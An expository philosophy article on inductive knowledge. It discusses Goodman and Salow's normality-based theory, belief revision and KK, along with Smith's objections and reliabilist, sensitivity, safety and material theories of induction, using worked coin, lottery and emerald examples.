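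It also requires there to be facts about what colour each emerald would have had. Bacon admits that without aliens nothing seems to settle them, and compares the question to asking how a coin that nobody flipped would have landed. Bacon's variant instead considers all the patterns that *might* have occurred without a law, but it assumes that those patterns would be similar to one another. If any pattern at all might have occurred, the person could rule out none of them.

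Bacon also restricts the meaning of "would". Suppose you have to press one of two buttons. I know that one of them would kill me, but I don't know which. You do know, and you don't want to kill me. I can truly say that if you pressed button 1, I would survive, since you would press it only if it were safe. But if button 1 is the lethal one, there is also a sense in which I would die if you pressed it. The inference about what could easily have happened works only with the first sense, which already depends on what a person can rule out. So the model describes how different pieces of knowledge fit together but cannot explain knowledge in terms of something more basic.

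Bacon develops the model as a version of the prior-knowledge theory, but the model is compatible with both theories. A defender of bonus knowledge could use the same margin to say when observations entitle a person to infer that there is a law, while accepting that the person could not rule out any lawless pattern before looking.

### Different answers for different questions

Goodman and Salow have worked out models of both kinds for the bag of coins. In one, the person knows in advance that a fair coin won't land heads too many or too few times. They can therefore learn from 100 heads that the coin is double-headed, but not from the first 50, because for all they know the coin is fair and will land tails on the next 50 flips, giving an ordinary total. This is a bad result, since the odds that the coin is double-headed are by then 2<sup>50</sup> (about a quadrillion) to 1, and Goodman and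 Salow call the model oversimple.

In *Knowledge from Probability*, Goodman and Salow prefer a model that gives the person bonus knowledge. They treat what a person knows as depending on which question is under discussion. If the question is which coin it is and how each flip will land, 100 heads in a row is as probable as any other sequence from a fair coin, so the person cannot rule it out in advance. After the person sees 100 heads, the only possibilities left are the fluke and the double-headed coin, and the person can rule out the fluke. But if the question is whether the coin is fair and how many heads there will be, the person knows beforehand that a fair coin won't land heads every time, because that total is far less probable than most others.

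## Ruling out what would be too abnormal

Goodman and Salow's answers about the bag of coins come from a general theory of inductive knowledge they have developed in several papers since 2017. According to this theory, even if a situation fits your evidence, you know you are not in it if it is sufficiently less normal than your actual situation. Goodman and Salow use the word "normal" mostly because other philosophers do, and invite readers to think "plausible" instead if that helps.

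Here, a person's *evidence* means the starting points they already know, such as the reading on a scale. Their inductive knowledge is whatever they know beyond that.

### Normal and sufficiently more normal

Bjorn weighs himself on a cheap scale, which reads 175.4 pounds. Since the scale may be wrong, his evidence is consistent with any weight, but the larger the error, the less normal the situation. If he could rule out every situation less normal than his own, then whenever the scale happened to be exactly right, he would know that he weighs exactly 175.4 pounds, and nobody can learn that from a cheap scale. We could avoid this result by treating errors of less than a pound as just as normal as an exact reading, but it would be odd if the size of an error mattered only above a pound.

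The theory therefore uses two relations. One situation can be *at least as normal* as another, and it can be *sufficiently more normal*. Differences in normality that are too small to be sufficient can add up to one that is. The theory also requires that if A is at least as normal as B, B is sufficiently more normal than C, and C is at least as normal as D, then A is sufficiently more normal than D.

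Suppose one situation is sufficiently more normal than another when the scale's error is at least a pound smaller in the first. A rational person believes they are not in any situation that is sufficiently less normal than another that fits their evidence. The most normal situation for Bjorn is the one where the scale is exactly right, so he believes the error is less than a pound.

His beliefs depend only on his evidence, but his knowledge also depends on his real weight. On the simplest definition that Goodman and Salow consider, he can rule out the situations that are sufficiently less normal than his own. If the scale is exactly right, he knows everything he believes. If he weighs 173.9 pounds, the scale is off by 1.5 pounds, and he knows only that it is off by less than 2.5. If he weighs 190, he knows almost nothing about his weight, although he still believes that he weighs about 175.

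Simple safety theories can't explain why Bjorn can rule out a large error when the scale is accurate, but can't rule out that the scale is accurate when the error is large. Goodman and Salow admit that defenders of these theories could adopt a kind of closeness that works in only one direction.

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard's example of Temp is harder for safety theories. Temp reads the temperature from a broken thermometer whose readings fluctuate at random, while someone out of sight keeps adjusting the heating to match them. His belief could not easily be false, but he doesn't seem to know the temperature. A situation in which the thermometer is broken and nobody is adjusting the heating would be at least as normal as his actual one, so he cannot rule it out, and in that situation his reading would probably be wrong.

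### Normality from probability

So far the theory relies on our judgements about what is more normal than what. Goodman and Salow also propose a way to calculate these comparisons from probabilities, which would let them explain inductive knowledge in terms that even sceptics about it usually accept.

The calculation starts from a *question*, which groups situations by their answers. The normality of a situation is the probability, given the person's evidence, of the answer that is true in it. Using the probability of the situation itself would not work, because that depends on how much detail we include in its description. In full detail, all the situations may be equally probable, like the possible sequences of 100 fair coin flips.

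The calculation also needs a threshold *t*, such as .99. For any situation *w*, let *τ*(*w*) be the probability, given the evidence, that things are no more normal than they are in *w*. Then *w* is sufficiently more normal than *v* if

1 − *τ*(*v*)/*τ*(*w*) ≥ *t*.

*w* is sufficiently more normal than *v* if, given that things are no more normal than in *w*, the probability that they are still more normal than in *v* is at least *t*.

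*Normality and Probability*, a set of slides by Goodman and Salow (2021), gives a simple rule for belief. A rational person ranks the answers to a question from most to least probable, goes down the list, keeping ties together, until the total probability reaches *t*, and believes that one of those answers is true. So whatever they believe has a probability of at least *t*, and their beliefs about a single question are always consistent.

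Suppose a woman flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the question is which flip that will be. The probability is 1/2 for the first flip, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on. These add up to 63/64 (about 98.4 per cent) over the first six flips and 127/128 (about 99.2 per cent) over the first seven. With a threshold of .99, an onlooker therefore believes that the coin will land heads within seven flips. By the formula, *τ* is 1 for the situation where heads comes on the first flip and 1/128 for the situation where it comes on the eighth, and 1 − 1/128 is above .99.

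This gives a precise answer to the puzzle about the row of fair coins. If the coin is going to land heads on the first flip, the onlooker knows that there won't be an eighth flip, but for all he knows there will be a seventh. He also knows that the seventh won't land tails.

### The coin from the bag

For the coin that is either fair or double-headed, Goodman and Salow set the threshold at .99999999. They first take the question to be which coin it is and how each of the 100 flips will land. The double-headed coin is the most probable answer, at 1/2. Each of the 2<sup>100</sup> possible sequences from a fair coin has a probability of 1/2<sup>101</sup>, so all are equally normal, including the fluke of 100 heads.

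Before the first flip, the probability that things are no more normal than the fluke is therefore the probability that the coin is fair, 1/2. The formula gives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, far below the threshold, so the person cannot rule out the fluke.

After 100 heads only two situations remain. The probability that things are no more normal than the fluke is then the probability of the fluke, 1/(2<sup>100</sup> + 1). One minus this is far above the threshold, so if the coin is double-headed, the person now knows that it is. Even 27 heads are enough, since the odds against a fluke are then about 134 million to 1.

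Now suppose the question is which coin it is and *how many* heads there will be. A fair coin can give 50 heads in about 10<sup>29</sup> ways and 100 heads in only one. The only answer as improbable as the fluke is a fair coin that lands tails every time. So on this question the fluke is among the least normal situations:

| | Which coin, and the exact sequence | Which coin, and the number of heads |
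|---|---|---|
| Probability, before the flips, that things are no more normal than the fluke | 1/2 | 1/2<sup>100</sup> |
| Can the person rule out the fluke before the flips? | No | Yes |
| The same probability after 100 heads | 1/(2<sup>100</sup> + 1) | 1/(2<sup>100</sup> + 1) |
| Can the person rule out the fluke afterwards, if the coin is double-headed? | Yes | Yes |

When the question is how many times the coin will land heads, the person knows quite a lot beforehand. If the coin turns out to be double-headed, they knew all along that a fair coin would land heads between 23 and 77 times.

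The prior-knowledge and bonus-knowledge theories may therefore both be right, each about a different question. The question also limits what a person can learn. If the only question is how many heads there will be, seeing 100 heads answers it completely but does not distinguish the two coins, so relative to that question the person does not learn that the coin is double-headed.

The method works for chances too. Someone can come to know how many sides of a die are red by rolling it enough times. But the method always requires prior probabilities. If a person gave every sequence of emerald colours the same prior probability, observing 100 green emeralds would leave every pattern of colours among the other 900 equally normal. So the theory explains how a fluke need not prevent knowledge, but the person must already have a prior that allows them to learn.

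### Beliefs that new evidence overturns

The onlooker who believes that the coin will land heads within seven flips can't rule out that the first flip will land tails. If it does, he will then believe that the coin will land heads within the *next* seven flips, that is, by the eighth flip. So he will have given up his belief that it would take no more than seven flips, after learning something compatible with everything he believed.

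The standard theory of belief revision, AGM, does not allow this. It dates from 1985 and is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. Under AGM, when you learn something compatible with your beliefs, you should add it to them, draw the consequences and give up none of them.

*Belief revision normalized*, by Goodman and Salow in the *Journal of Philosophical Logic*, gives an example that is hard for AGM's defenders to explain away. A bag contains either five red balls and five black, or six red and four black. In fact it has six red. You draw a ball, note its colour, put it back and repeat. If you can ever learn from experience which kind of bag it is, there will be a first draw after which you should believe that it has six red balls. That draw must have been red. Suppose the next is black. You had no reason to rule that out, since even a bag with six red balls gives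 black 40 per cent of the time. But the two draws together favour the bag with five of each by 25 to 24, and you did not believe that there were six red balls before you made them. So you should now give up the belief.

The principle fails even if, as an AGM defender could say, the onlooker in the coin case should have had no beliefs about the flips. His beliefs would then have been compatible with the coin landing tails a million times, and if he saw that happen, he should stop believing that the coin is fair.

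Goodman and Salow (2023) show in *Belief Revision from Probability* that the principles holding on their theory are much weaker than those of AGM but stronger than those of the threshold view, on which a person believes whatever is probable enough. One principle that still holds is that learning something you already believed should never make you switch from believing a claim to disbelieving it.

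Ahmadian, also in the *Journal of Philosophical Logic*, developed formal logics for the theory and proved them sound and complete, meaning their rules yield exactly the principles that hold in every model of this kind. Ahmadian also suggests ways to relax some of the more controversial conditions.

### Learning from evidence that left the conclusion open

In the bag case with the exact-sequence question, the person learns that the coin lands heads 100 times and infers that it is not fair, although beforehand it was an open possibility that the coin was fair and would land heads 100 times. This violates Inferential Anti-Dogmatism. Goodman and his co-authors assumed that principle without argument in their 2014 paper about the row of coins. Goodman and Salow now reject it, though they say they "do not reject [it] lightly".

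They have arguments that do not depend on the bag. Suppose a radioactive atom will probably last a very long time, and its chance of decaying in the next minute stays the same for as long as it exists. You believe that it will decay eventually, but not within, say, the next 1,000 minutes. A minute later the atom is still there, as you believed it would be. Since its chance of decaying has not changed, you should again believe that it will last at least another 1,000 minutes, which is a minute longer than you believed before.

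Goodman and Salow think that all of these beliefs can be knowledge. If so, you learned that the atom will last 1,001 minutes by observing that it had lasted one. But before you looked, for all you knew, the atom would last one minute but not 1,001. You already knew by induction that it would last one minute, so the observation only added that fact to your evidence.

One can object that we never know that such an atom will survive the next minute. Goodman and Salow reply with the case of a passenger who has had the same bus driver every day for months. Every driver leaves eventually, but it would be very sceptical to say that the passenger should never believe the same driver will be there tomorrow, since predicting that the next case will fit the pattern is the most basic kind of induction.

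The simple probabilistic model does not give the desired result for the atom. If the question is in which minute the atom will decay, the first minute is the most probable answer, so nobody can rule it out. The atom's case needs a more elaborate model. But the simple model does produce a smaller violation of the principle. Suppose the woman's coin lands heads on the first flip, and the onlooker, who isn't watching, knows that it took no more than seven flips. A friend then tells him that it took no more than seven. Given this evidence, the probability that it took no more than six is 126/127, or about 99.2 per cent. He therefore comes to know that it took no more than six, which he didn't know before.

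It sounds strange that he can learn anything from being told what he already knew. But if his knowledge was only inductive, there was a small chance that it was false, and his friend has removed that chance. This makes it less surprising that he can now rule out a little more.

### Who sets the question?

According to Goodman and Salow, the context in which someone uses the word "know" supplies the question, and they call it an urgent problem to explain how. Until someone does, the theory is hard to test against ordinary judgements, because a defender can often find a question on which the theory matches them.

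Some questions also make knowledge very easy. If the question is just whether a particular claim is true, anyone for whom it is true and probable enough knows it. Suppose ticket 417 in a big lottery will lose. Relative to "Will ticket 417 lose?", its holder knows that it will, but relative to "Which ticket will win?", all the possible winners are equally normal and the holder doesn't know this. This may be the best explanation of why our judgements about lotteries are so inconsistent, but Goodman and Salow acknowledge that one might deny that such easy questions arise in any context.

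They also found a problem with their own formula. Suppose Alice holds 999 tickets in a fair lottery, and each of a million other people holds 1,000. If the question is who will win, Alice's victory is slightly less probable than any other answer, and the formula implies that someone can know that she will lose. It also implies that if Bob joins with 1,001 tickets, nobody can know that *he* will lose. They suggest a further condition for ruling out a situation: the answer true in the more normal situation must also be much more probable than the answer true in the less normal one. Alice is nearly as likely to win as anyone else, so nobody could then rule out her victory. They prefer this version but leave it out of their main discussion for simplicity. The extra condition makes no difference to the coin from the bag, but the example of the friend's report no longer works. With a threshold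 of .99, the onlooker could rule out heads on the seventh flip only if it were at most a hundredth as probable as heads on the first, but it is 1/64 as probable. Hearing that there were no more than seven flips would then teach him nothing new about the outcome.

In 2021, Sam Carter and Simon Goldstein proposed a theory in which knowledge does not depend on a question. Situations can be more or less normal in many respects, and the total amount of abnormality is one of them. If there are enough respects, having nothing abnormal in a situation is itself abnormal, so a person can know that something will be out of the ordinary. But Goodman and Salow point out that a person can then also know a long conjunction that is improbable as a whole. Goodman and Salow's own theory rules this out, because it implies that whatever a person knows relative to a question is probable.

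### Smith's striking sequences

Smith has replied to Goodman and Salow with a puzzle about 100 fair coins. The coins are as likely to all land heads as to land in any given nondescript sequence, such as one that begins HTTHTHTTTH. Yet we seem to be justified in believing that they won't all land heads, but not that they won't land in the nondescript sequence. Smith distinguishes three responses. On the *lavish* stance, we may believe of every sequence that it won't occur. On the *austere* stance, which Smith favours, we may not believe this of any sequence. On the *differential* stance, we may believe it of some sequences and not others.

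Goodman and Salow's theory is differential when the question is how many heads there will be. With a threshold of .9, we may believe that there will be between 42 and 58. This is more sensible than the lavish stance, which also lets us believe that there will be between 44 and 100, that there will be between 0 and 56, and that there won't be exactly 50.

But now suppose that someone has painted a yellow dot on one side of each coin, sometimes on the heads side and sometimes on the tails side. It seems that we are just as justified in believing that between 42 and 58 yellow dots will show. We can go on adding dots of other colours, and in the end these beliefs may contradict one another. Smith has a miniature example with four coins:

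| Coin | Dots on the heads side | Dots on the tails side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellow, green, pink | none |
| 2 | yellow | green, pink |
| 3 | green | yellow, pink |
| 4 | pink | yellow, green |

The most probable number of heads is two, and the most probable number of dots showing in each colour is also two. But whenever exactly two coins land heads, one colour shows either four dots or none. For example, if coins 1 and 2 land heads and the others tails, all four yellow dots show.

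Goodman and Salow can reply that each of these beliefs answers a different question, and that no single question supports all of them. Smith finds this hard to accept. Once we notice the yellow dots, the question may become how many heads and how many yellow dots there will be. If half of the dots are on heads sides, we can then say only that there will be between 40 and 60 heads. The dots don't affect how the coins land, yet noticing them has changed what we can truly claim to be justified in believing.

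Smith also uses the lottery in which each ticket corresponds to a sequence of 100 flips to make an argument about action. Suppose that my ticket has 59 heads and my friend Bruce's has 58. It would obviously be irrational to offer him money to swap, because the tickets have the same chance of winning. But it seems rational if I am justified in believing that my ticket will lose and not justified in believing that his will. Goodman and Salow therefore have to loosen the connection between justified belief and rational action. This doesn't seem a very serious problem, since anyone who compares the tickets' chances will see no reason to swap, and Smith already accepts that it can be irrational to act on a justified belief when the stakes are high.

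The objection in the other direction is more serious. Goodman and Salow agree with Smith that how one fair coin lands can never make a sufficient difference to how normal a situation is. But Smith also holds that it makes no difference at all, and they reply that small differences can add up. If they could not, we could hardly learn anything from scientific instruments. The error in a reading is partly the sum of many small chance events, like the number of heads in a series of flips, so if we could not rule out 100 heads in a row, we could not rule out an enormous error either.

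Smith replies that a scale has a function and a set of coins does not. A very large error, whatever its cause, means that the scale is not working properly, and that needs explaining. But Smith concedes that we can easily lose our justification for believing a scale's reading. If we learn that one particular outcome of some random process would have badly disrupted the reading, we can't justifiably believe that the reading is accurate, because that would mean ruling out the outcome. Smith argues that the differential stance has a similar problem. In Smith's example, a cat is shut in a box that will fill with gas if 100 coins land in a certain nondescript sequence. If the question is how many heads there will be, we can't rule out that sequence, and so can't justifiably believe that the cat will survive. Goodman and Salow could say that the question has changed to whether the cat will survive,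 which is at least what most people would be asking.

### Knowing that one knows

According to the *KK* principle, anyone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it. KK can hold or fail in Goodman and Salow's theory, depending on how we define knowledge.

Under the *margin definition*, which was applied to Bjorn above, a situation is open for you if it fits your evidence and is not sufficiently less normal than your own. Under the *no-margin definition*, a situation is open for you if it fits your evidence and is either at least as normal as your own or not sufficiently less normal than any other situation that fits your evidence. The definitions differ over situations only slightly less normal than yours. Goodman and Salow associate the margin definition with Timothy Williamson, who rejects KK, and the no-margin definition with Robert Stalnaker, who accepts it.

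The two definitions give different results for the woman who flips a coin until it lands heads. The onlooker always believes that she will need at most seven flips.

| The flip that will land heads | What he knows on the margin definition | What he knows on the no-margin definition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 7 flips | at most 7 flips |
| 2 | at most 8 | at most 7 |
| 7 | at most 13 | at most 7 |
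| 9 | at most 15 | at most 9 |

Suppose the second flip will land heads. On the margin definition, the onlooker knows that there will be at most eight flips. But for all he knows there will be exactly eight, and in that case he would know only that there will be at most 14. So he doesn't know that he knows there will be at most eight, and KK fails. His belief that there will be at most seven is true and justified, but not knowledge.

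On the no-margin definition, he knows that there will be at most seven. He would also know this in every situation open for him, so he knows that he knows it.

KK is attractive, because it is odd to say "It will take at most eight flips, but I can't tell whether I know that." But the no-margin definition also has strange consequences. If the ninth flip will be the first to land heads, the onlooker knows in advance that there will be at most nine flips. So he knows that the ninth flip won't land tails, even though the coin is fair and the woman really will make that flip. On the margin definition, he can never rule out tails on a flip that she will really make, as Dorr, Goodman and Hawthorne proposed.

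On the no-margin definition, the onlooker can also lose knowledge by watching. If the second flip will land heads, he knows at the start that there will be at most seven flips, but after seeing the first land tails he knows only that there will be at most eight. On the margin definition, he knows both before and after that there will be at most eight.

In their first paper on the theory, Goodman and Salow asked whether this loss of knowledge could help to defend KK. Perhaps people can know that a flip in the distant future won't land tails, and lose this knowledge once there is a substantial chance that it will. They found that this defence fails if nobody tells the onlooker what happens. Suppose the first flip lands heads, the woman stops, and he doesn't find out. He knows there will be at most seven flips, so he knows the seventh won't land tails, but he doesn't know whether it will take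 place. He waits until the time when she would have made it. If KK is true, he knows that he still knows it won't land tails. If he also knows that a substantial chance of tails would prevent this knowledge, he can deduce that she is not about to make a seventh flip. So he has learned more about an experiment that is already over, just by waiting.

A defender of KK therefore has to say that a chance of tails does not itself prevent someone from knowing that the coin won't land tails, though *knowing* about that chance does. Goodman and Salow admit that this needs explaining. They propose that we are entitled to assume that things are fairly normal, given our evidence. When the onlooker learns that the coin has landed tails several times, his evidence rules out the most normal outcomes, and he can no longer dismiss the ones that are only slightly less normal. Similarly, they say, someone who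 reads a true report in a reliable newspaper and then sees a misprint in another paper that contradicts it knows less than someone who read only the first paper.

A stopped clock provides another argument for the margin definition. Someone looks at a clock that has stopped at 12, and it happens to be noon. They have noticed a queue forming at the coffee shop, which is slightly more normal on the hour than at other times. A situation in which the clock has stopped and it is 12:15 is therefore slightly less normal than their own. On the no-margin definition, they can rule out that situation and all the others in which the clock has stopped and it is not about noon, so they know the time from a stopped clock. On the margin definition, a slight difference in normality is not enough to rule a situation out, so for all they know it is 12:15. Goodman and Salow call this an important consideration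 in favour of margins but think it is less decisive than it looks.

Their account of how someone learns from 100 heads that a coin is double-headed is the same on both definitions. After the flips, a double-headed coin is by far the most normal possibility left, and if the coin is in fact double-headed, the person knows the same things on both definitions.

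## Reliable methods and local facts as sources of knowledge

On Goodman and Salow's theory, someone who has seen 100 heads can know that the coin is double-headed as long as nothing abnormal has happened. They do not first have to prove that nothing has. Philosophers call a view *externalist* if it allows knowledge to depend on facts that the knower cannot establish. The best-known externalist view is *reliabilism*, which in its simplest form holds that a true belief is knowledge if it came from a process that generally produces true beliefs.

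### Why reliability might be enough

David Papineau argues for reliabilism in *Reliabilism, Induction, and Scepticism* by asking why anyone wants knowledge, a question he takes from Bernard Williams. People want their beliefs to be true. But we already think our beliefs are true, so we cannot find the false ones just by looking through them. We can avoid error only by forming beliefs in ways that generally lead to true ones. Papineau proposes that knowledge is the state someone needs to be in to avoid error.

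On this view, knowledge does not require certainty, because a method that would mislead us in a different world may not mislead us in this one. People also don't need to know that their methods are reliable. If human vision generally produces true beliefs about furniture, we can know that there is a table in front of us without knowing how vision works.

Reliabilists can therefore accept most of Hume's dilemma. They can agree that nobody has a non-circular argument that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, but deny that anybody needs one. On their view, someone who concludes from a sample that the next emerald is green knows it as long as it is true and this way of forming beliefs is reliable. The philosopher Job de Grefte argues that externalist theories commonly dissolve the problem of induction.

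Papineau also asks how reliable a method must be. If a forecasting method is right 95 per cent of the time, we should have a credence of .95 in its forecasts, and it would be foolish to stake a million pounds on one to win a penny. He suggests that a method is reliable enough for knowledge if it justifies the confidence we ordinarily expect of someone who believes something. It must also work in some circumstances that never arise. We can't foresee exactly when we will use a method, so to avoid error we need one that would work in any circumstances that, as far as we can tell, we might meet.

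### Using induction to support induction

If induction is reliable, can anyone find that out? An argument is *premise-circular* if its conclusion is among its premises. It is *rule-circular* if it concludes that a rule of inference is a good one and uses that same rule to get there. *NMA Reliabilism and a Methodological Version of the Generality Problem* traces the idea that rule-circularity is harmless to Richard Braithwaite and Max Black, who used it in the 1950s to defend inductive arguments for induction. James Van Cleve developed such an argument in 1984. His rule is roughly that if most of the As we have examined were Bs, we may conclude that most As are Bs. He applies it to inductive inferences themselves:

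- Most of my past inductive inferences that started from true premises led to true conclusions.
- So most inductive inferences that start from true premises lead to true conclusions.

The conclusion is not one of the premises. Hume would object that the argument presupposes that induction works. A reliabilist can reply that induction must be reliable for the argument to give us knowledge, but nobody has to know beforehand that it is. If the rule is reliable and we know the premise, we can come to know the conclusion by using the rule.

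But bad rules can support themselves in the same way. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton recalls Wesley Salmon's rule that if most As so far have *not* been B, we should conclude that the next A will be B. This rule has usually failed, so, by the rule, it will succeed next time. Salmon also imagined a crystal gazer who looks into a crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing works, and concludes that it does. Igor Douven imagines a community that always infers the *worst* explanation of the evidence. The worst explanation of its hopeless theories is that its method is reliable, so the community concludes that it is.

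Reliabilists answer that these arguments have the same form as Van Cleve's but use unreliable rules, so they produce no knowledge. This will not persuade a counter-inductivist, who thinks that induction is the unreliable rule. But reliabilists are trying to explain how people could have inductive knowledge, not to persuade someone who doubts that they do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* notes that epistemically circular arguments can't rationally convince anyone who doubts the conclusion, since that person will doubt the premises too.

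The article also describes a more serious difficulty, which concerns people who neither doubt a source nor know whether it is reliable. Suppose a driver knows nothing about a new car's fuel gauge. Every morning he reads it, believes the reading, notes that the gauge was right again, and eventually concludes that it is always right. Even if the gauge is reliable, he has not checked it. Van Cleve's argument is better because its premise could have turned out false. Someone who predicts that a loaf will be nourishing can test the prediction by eating it. But the counter-inductivist can check a premise the same way, and finds that counter-induction has usually failed. The record of past successes favours induction only for people who already take past success to count in a rule's favour.

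Norton thinks Van Cleve's premise is probably false anyway. People see patterns where there are none and credit a chance recovery to whatever treatment they were trying, which is why scientists use statistical analysis and controlled trials. Van Cleve also assumes that we know how to exclude words like "grue", and his rule does not work unless they are excluded. A reliabilist could reply that our knowledge comes from narrower methods, such as generalising from one sample of a pure chemical to others. This seems right, but then our knowledge does not come from the broad rule in Van Cleve's argument.

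### Right 999 times in 1,000

Reliabilists also face a version of the lottery problem. Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, describes a factory where exactly one widget in every 1,000 is defective. Two workers, Smith and Jones, know this, and each has a detector. Smith ignores his and stamps every widget "OK", so he is right 999 times in 1,000. Jones tests every widget carefully, but the detector is hard to use and she is wrong about three widgets in 1,000. Smith has the better record, and whenever they disagree he offers to bet at even odds that he is right. Yet it seems that Jones can know a widget is OK and Smith can't.

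Smith's better record is slightly misleading. Suppose Jones's error rate is .003 for good and defective widgets alike, as Adler assumes. Out of a million widgets, she passes 996,003 of the 999,000 good ones and 3 of the 1,000 defective ones. When she says that a widget is OK, she is therefore wrong about three times in a million, whereas Smith is wrong 1,000 times in a million. Jones does worse overall only because she rejects 2,997 good widgets. So a reliabilist can say that Jones's way of forming the belief that a widget is OK is much more reliable than Smith's.

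But this does not explain why Smith lacks knowledge. Many ordinary methods, such as asking a stranger for directions, must fail more than once in 1,000 uses. If they can give us knowledge and only the success rate matters, Smith should have knowledge too.

Adler's explanation is that Smith's procedure is certain to give one wrong answer in every batch of 1,000, while Jones is merely fallible and may get a whole batch right. He thinks philosophers who compare induction to a lottery confuse a fallible method with one that is certain to err. Suppose we know that Jim will be in Tallahassee next Monday. If someone asks whether we know that he won't have a heart attack first, we hesitate. But in Adler's view, our grounds for expecting him there already included what we knew about his health and an assumption that conditions would be normal. In a fair lottery, however, normal conditions include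 the chance that a given ticket will win.

Counting successes also fails to distinguish Bacon's two observers. One has seen 100 emeralds that are green by law, and the other has seen 100 that are green by fluke. They use the same method, and both are right that the next emerald is green. Adler mentions a test that does distinguish Smith from Jones, based on what each would have believed if the widget had been defective. Smith would still have believed that it was OK, but Jones almost certainly would not have.

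### If it had been false

Robert Nozick made this test a condition on knowledge in 1981. A belief is *sensitive* if the person would not have held it, using the same method, had it been false. To check this, we consider the possible situations that are most like the actual one except that the belief is false.

The condition is attractive, but it seems to rule out a lot of ordinary inductive knowledge. *Sensitivity and Inductive Knowledge Revisited* (Melchior 2021) discusses an example that Ernest Sosa gave in 1999. Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute in his high-rise building. Later, out on the street, he believes that the bag is in the basement, and he seems to know it. But if the bag were not there, it would have caught on something on the way down, and he would still believe it was in the basement. So his belief is not sensitive. Jonathan Vogel had been arguing since 1987 that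 the condition is incompatible with inductive knowledge. In one of his examples, 60 golfers are about to play a short but difficult hole, and a spectator believes that they won't all get a hole-in-one. If they were all going to get one, the spectator would still believe that they weren't.

Inductive evidence usually comes before the fact it supports, or is at least separate from it. If we change the fact and nothing else, the evidence and the belief stay the same.

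This is not true of every inductive belief, as the bag of coins shows. Suppose someone has seen a coin land heads 100 times and believes that it is double-headed. If they had drawn the fair coin, they would almost certainly have seen some tails and would not have believed this, so the belief is sensitive. They also believe that the next flip will land heads. If it were going to land tails and the first 100 flips were as before, they would still expect heads, so this belief is not sensitive. If knowledge requires sensitivity, they can know that the coin is double-headed without knowing that the next flip will land heads, even though the second follows from the first. Nozick was willing to reject closure, but this is a serious drawback.

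Melchior describes two responses. Kelly Becker accepts that inductive beliefs are not sensitive and holds that we know only that they are probably true. Kevin Wallbridge argues that when we consider what would happen if a belief were false, we should sometimes let the past differ too. It would be almost a miracle for the bag to get stuck, so if it weren't in the basement, that would presumably be because Ernie had never dropped it. He then wouldn't believe it was there, so his belief is sensitive.

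Melchior replies that both are wrong to expect one answer for all inductive beliefs:

- Carl has seen many black ravens and believes that the next one is black. If it weren't, it would be a rare albino, and the others would still be black.
- Rachel learns that many of her classmates got a B in an exam, some better prepared than she was and some worse, and believes that she got one too. Unknown to her, the examiner rolled a die and gave everyone the same grade. If she hadn't got a B, nor would they.
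- Miles has seen a particular blackbird that was black until yesterday, and believes that it still is.
- Sarah spent the day hiking with Tim, who was wearing a red T-shirt, and half an hour after they parted she believes that he still is. In one version, he picked the shirt by accident that morning and has no other with him. In another, he always hikes in red and has since gone into town, where he might conceivably have changed.

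| Belief | Sensitive if we hold the past fixed? | Sensitive if the past may differ? |
|---|---|---|
| Carl's, about the next raven | No | No |
| Rachel's, about her grade | Yes | Yes |
| Miles's, about the blackbird | No | Yes |
| Sarah's, if Tim picked the shirt by accident | No | Yes |
| Sarah's, if Tim always hikes in red | No | No |

We can suppose that all these people have equally good evidence, so Melchior finds it implausible that only some of them have knowledge, whichever way we treat the past. This objection is not decisive by itself, because anyone who agrees with Bacon that the two emerald observers have the same evidence but differ in knowledge already accepts differences of this kind. It is harder to accept that Carl doesn't know on either treatment of the past, since his belief about the raven is a completely ordinary piece of induction.

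### Whether it could easily have been false

A popular alternative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* attributes to Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard, reverses the direction of the test. A belief is *safe* if it would be true if the person held it, meaning that it is true whenever the person holds it in a situation close to the actual one. Ernie's belief is safe if bags hardly ever get stuck in the chute. It doesn't matter what he would believe if this bag were stuck, because that situation is too remote.

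Safety, the requirement that a belief could not easily have been false, explains why a sample can give knowledge when a law lies behind it but not when it is a fluke. Suppose someone has seen 100 green emeralds and expects the next to be green. If a law makes all emeralds green, this belief could be false only if there were no such law and the 100 were green anyway, which could not easily have happened. If the 100 are green only by fluke, the next could easily have been blue. So the observer knows in the first case but not in the second. To know, the observer must be right that there is a law, and a lawless world in which the sample still came out green must be remote, but the observer need not be able to tell that it is remote.

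The bag of coins is a harder case, because the person could easily have drawn the fair coin. A safety theorist who says that a fair coin could not easily have given 100 heads will find it hard to also deny that people know their lottery tickets will lose. Zhao and Baumann found this combination of opinions difficult for current safety theories.

Safety is also too easy to achieve when the belief is about the law itself. If laws could not easily have been different, a true belief in a law could not easily have been false, however someone formed it. Bacon's Beth, who looked at emeralds where aliens had destroyed every crystal that wasn't green, then has a true and safe belief that a law makes emeralds green, yet she doesn't seem to know it. A sensitivity condition correctly denies her this knowledge, because she would have believed the same thing without the law. Safety theorists can reply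 that Beth's method could easily have led to other false beliefs, but then, like reliabilists, they have to say what counts as the same method.

### Facts instead of rules

In *A Material Defense of Inductive Inference*, Norton (2022) defends a *material theory of induction*. According to this theory, facts about the subject matter license each inductive inference, and no rule licenses them all. He points out that the rule "Some As are B, so all As are B" nearly always leads to false conclusions, which we avoid only by choosing the As and Bs very carefully. Attempts to build the right choice into the rule have failed, and Norton thinks that other supposedly universal rules, including inference to the best explanation, do no better.

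After years of work, Marie Curie isolated a tenth of a gram of radium chloride. From this one sample, she concluded that radium chloride crystals are elongated needles that look exactly like barium chloride crystals. She did not conclude that all radium chloride is in Paris or at room temperature, though her sample was both. Chemists had spent much of the previous century establishing what Norton calls Haüy's Principle, that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic crystal form. One sample is therefore generally enough to identify that form. Some substances form more than one kind of crystal, so Curie was still taking a risk. Chemists also knew that similar compounds tend to form similar crystals, which further supported the comparison with barium.

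The theory explains why sample size matters a lot in some cases and little in others. If several samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can conclude that all bismuth does, because chemical elements generally have fixed melting points. Waxes generally don't, so we can't conclude that all wax melts at 91°C because several samples do.

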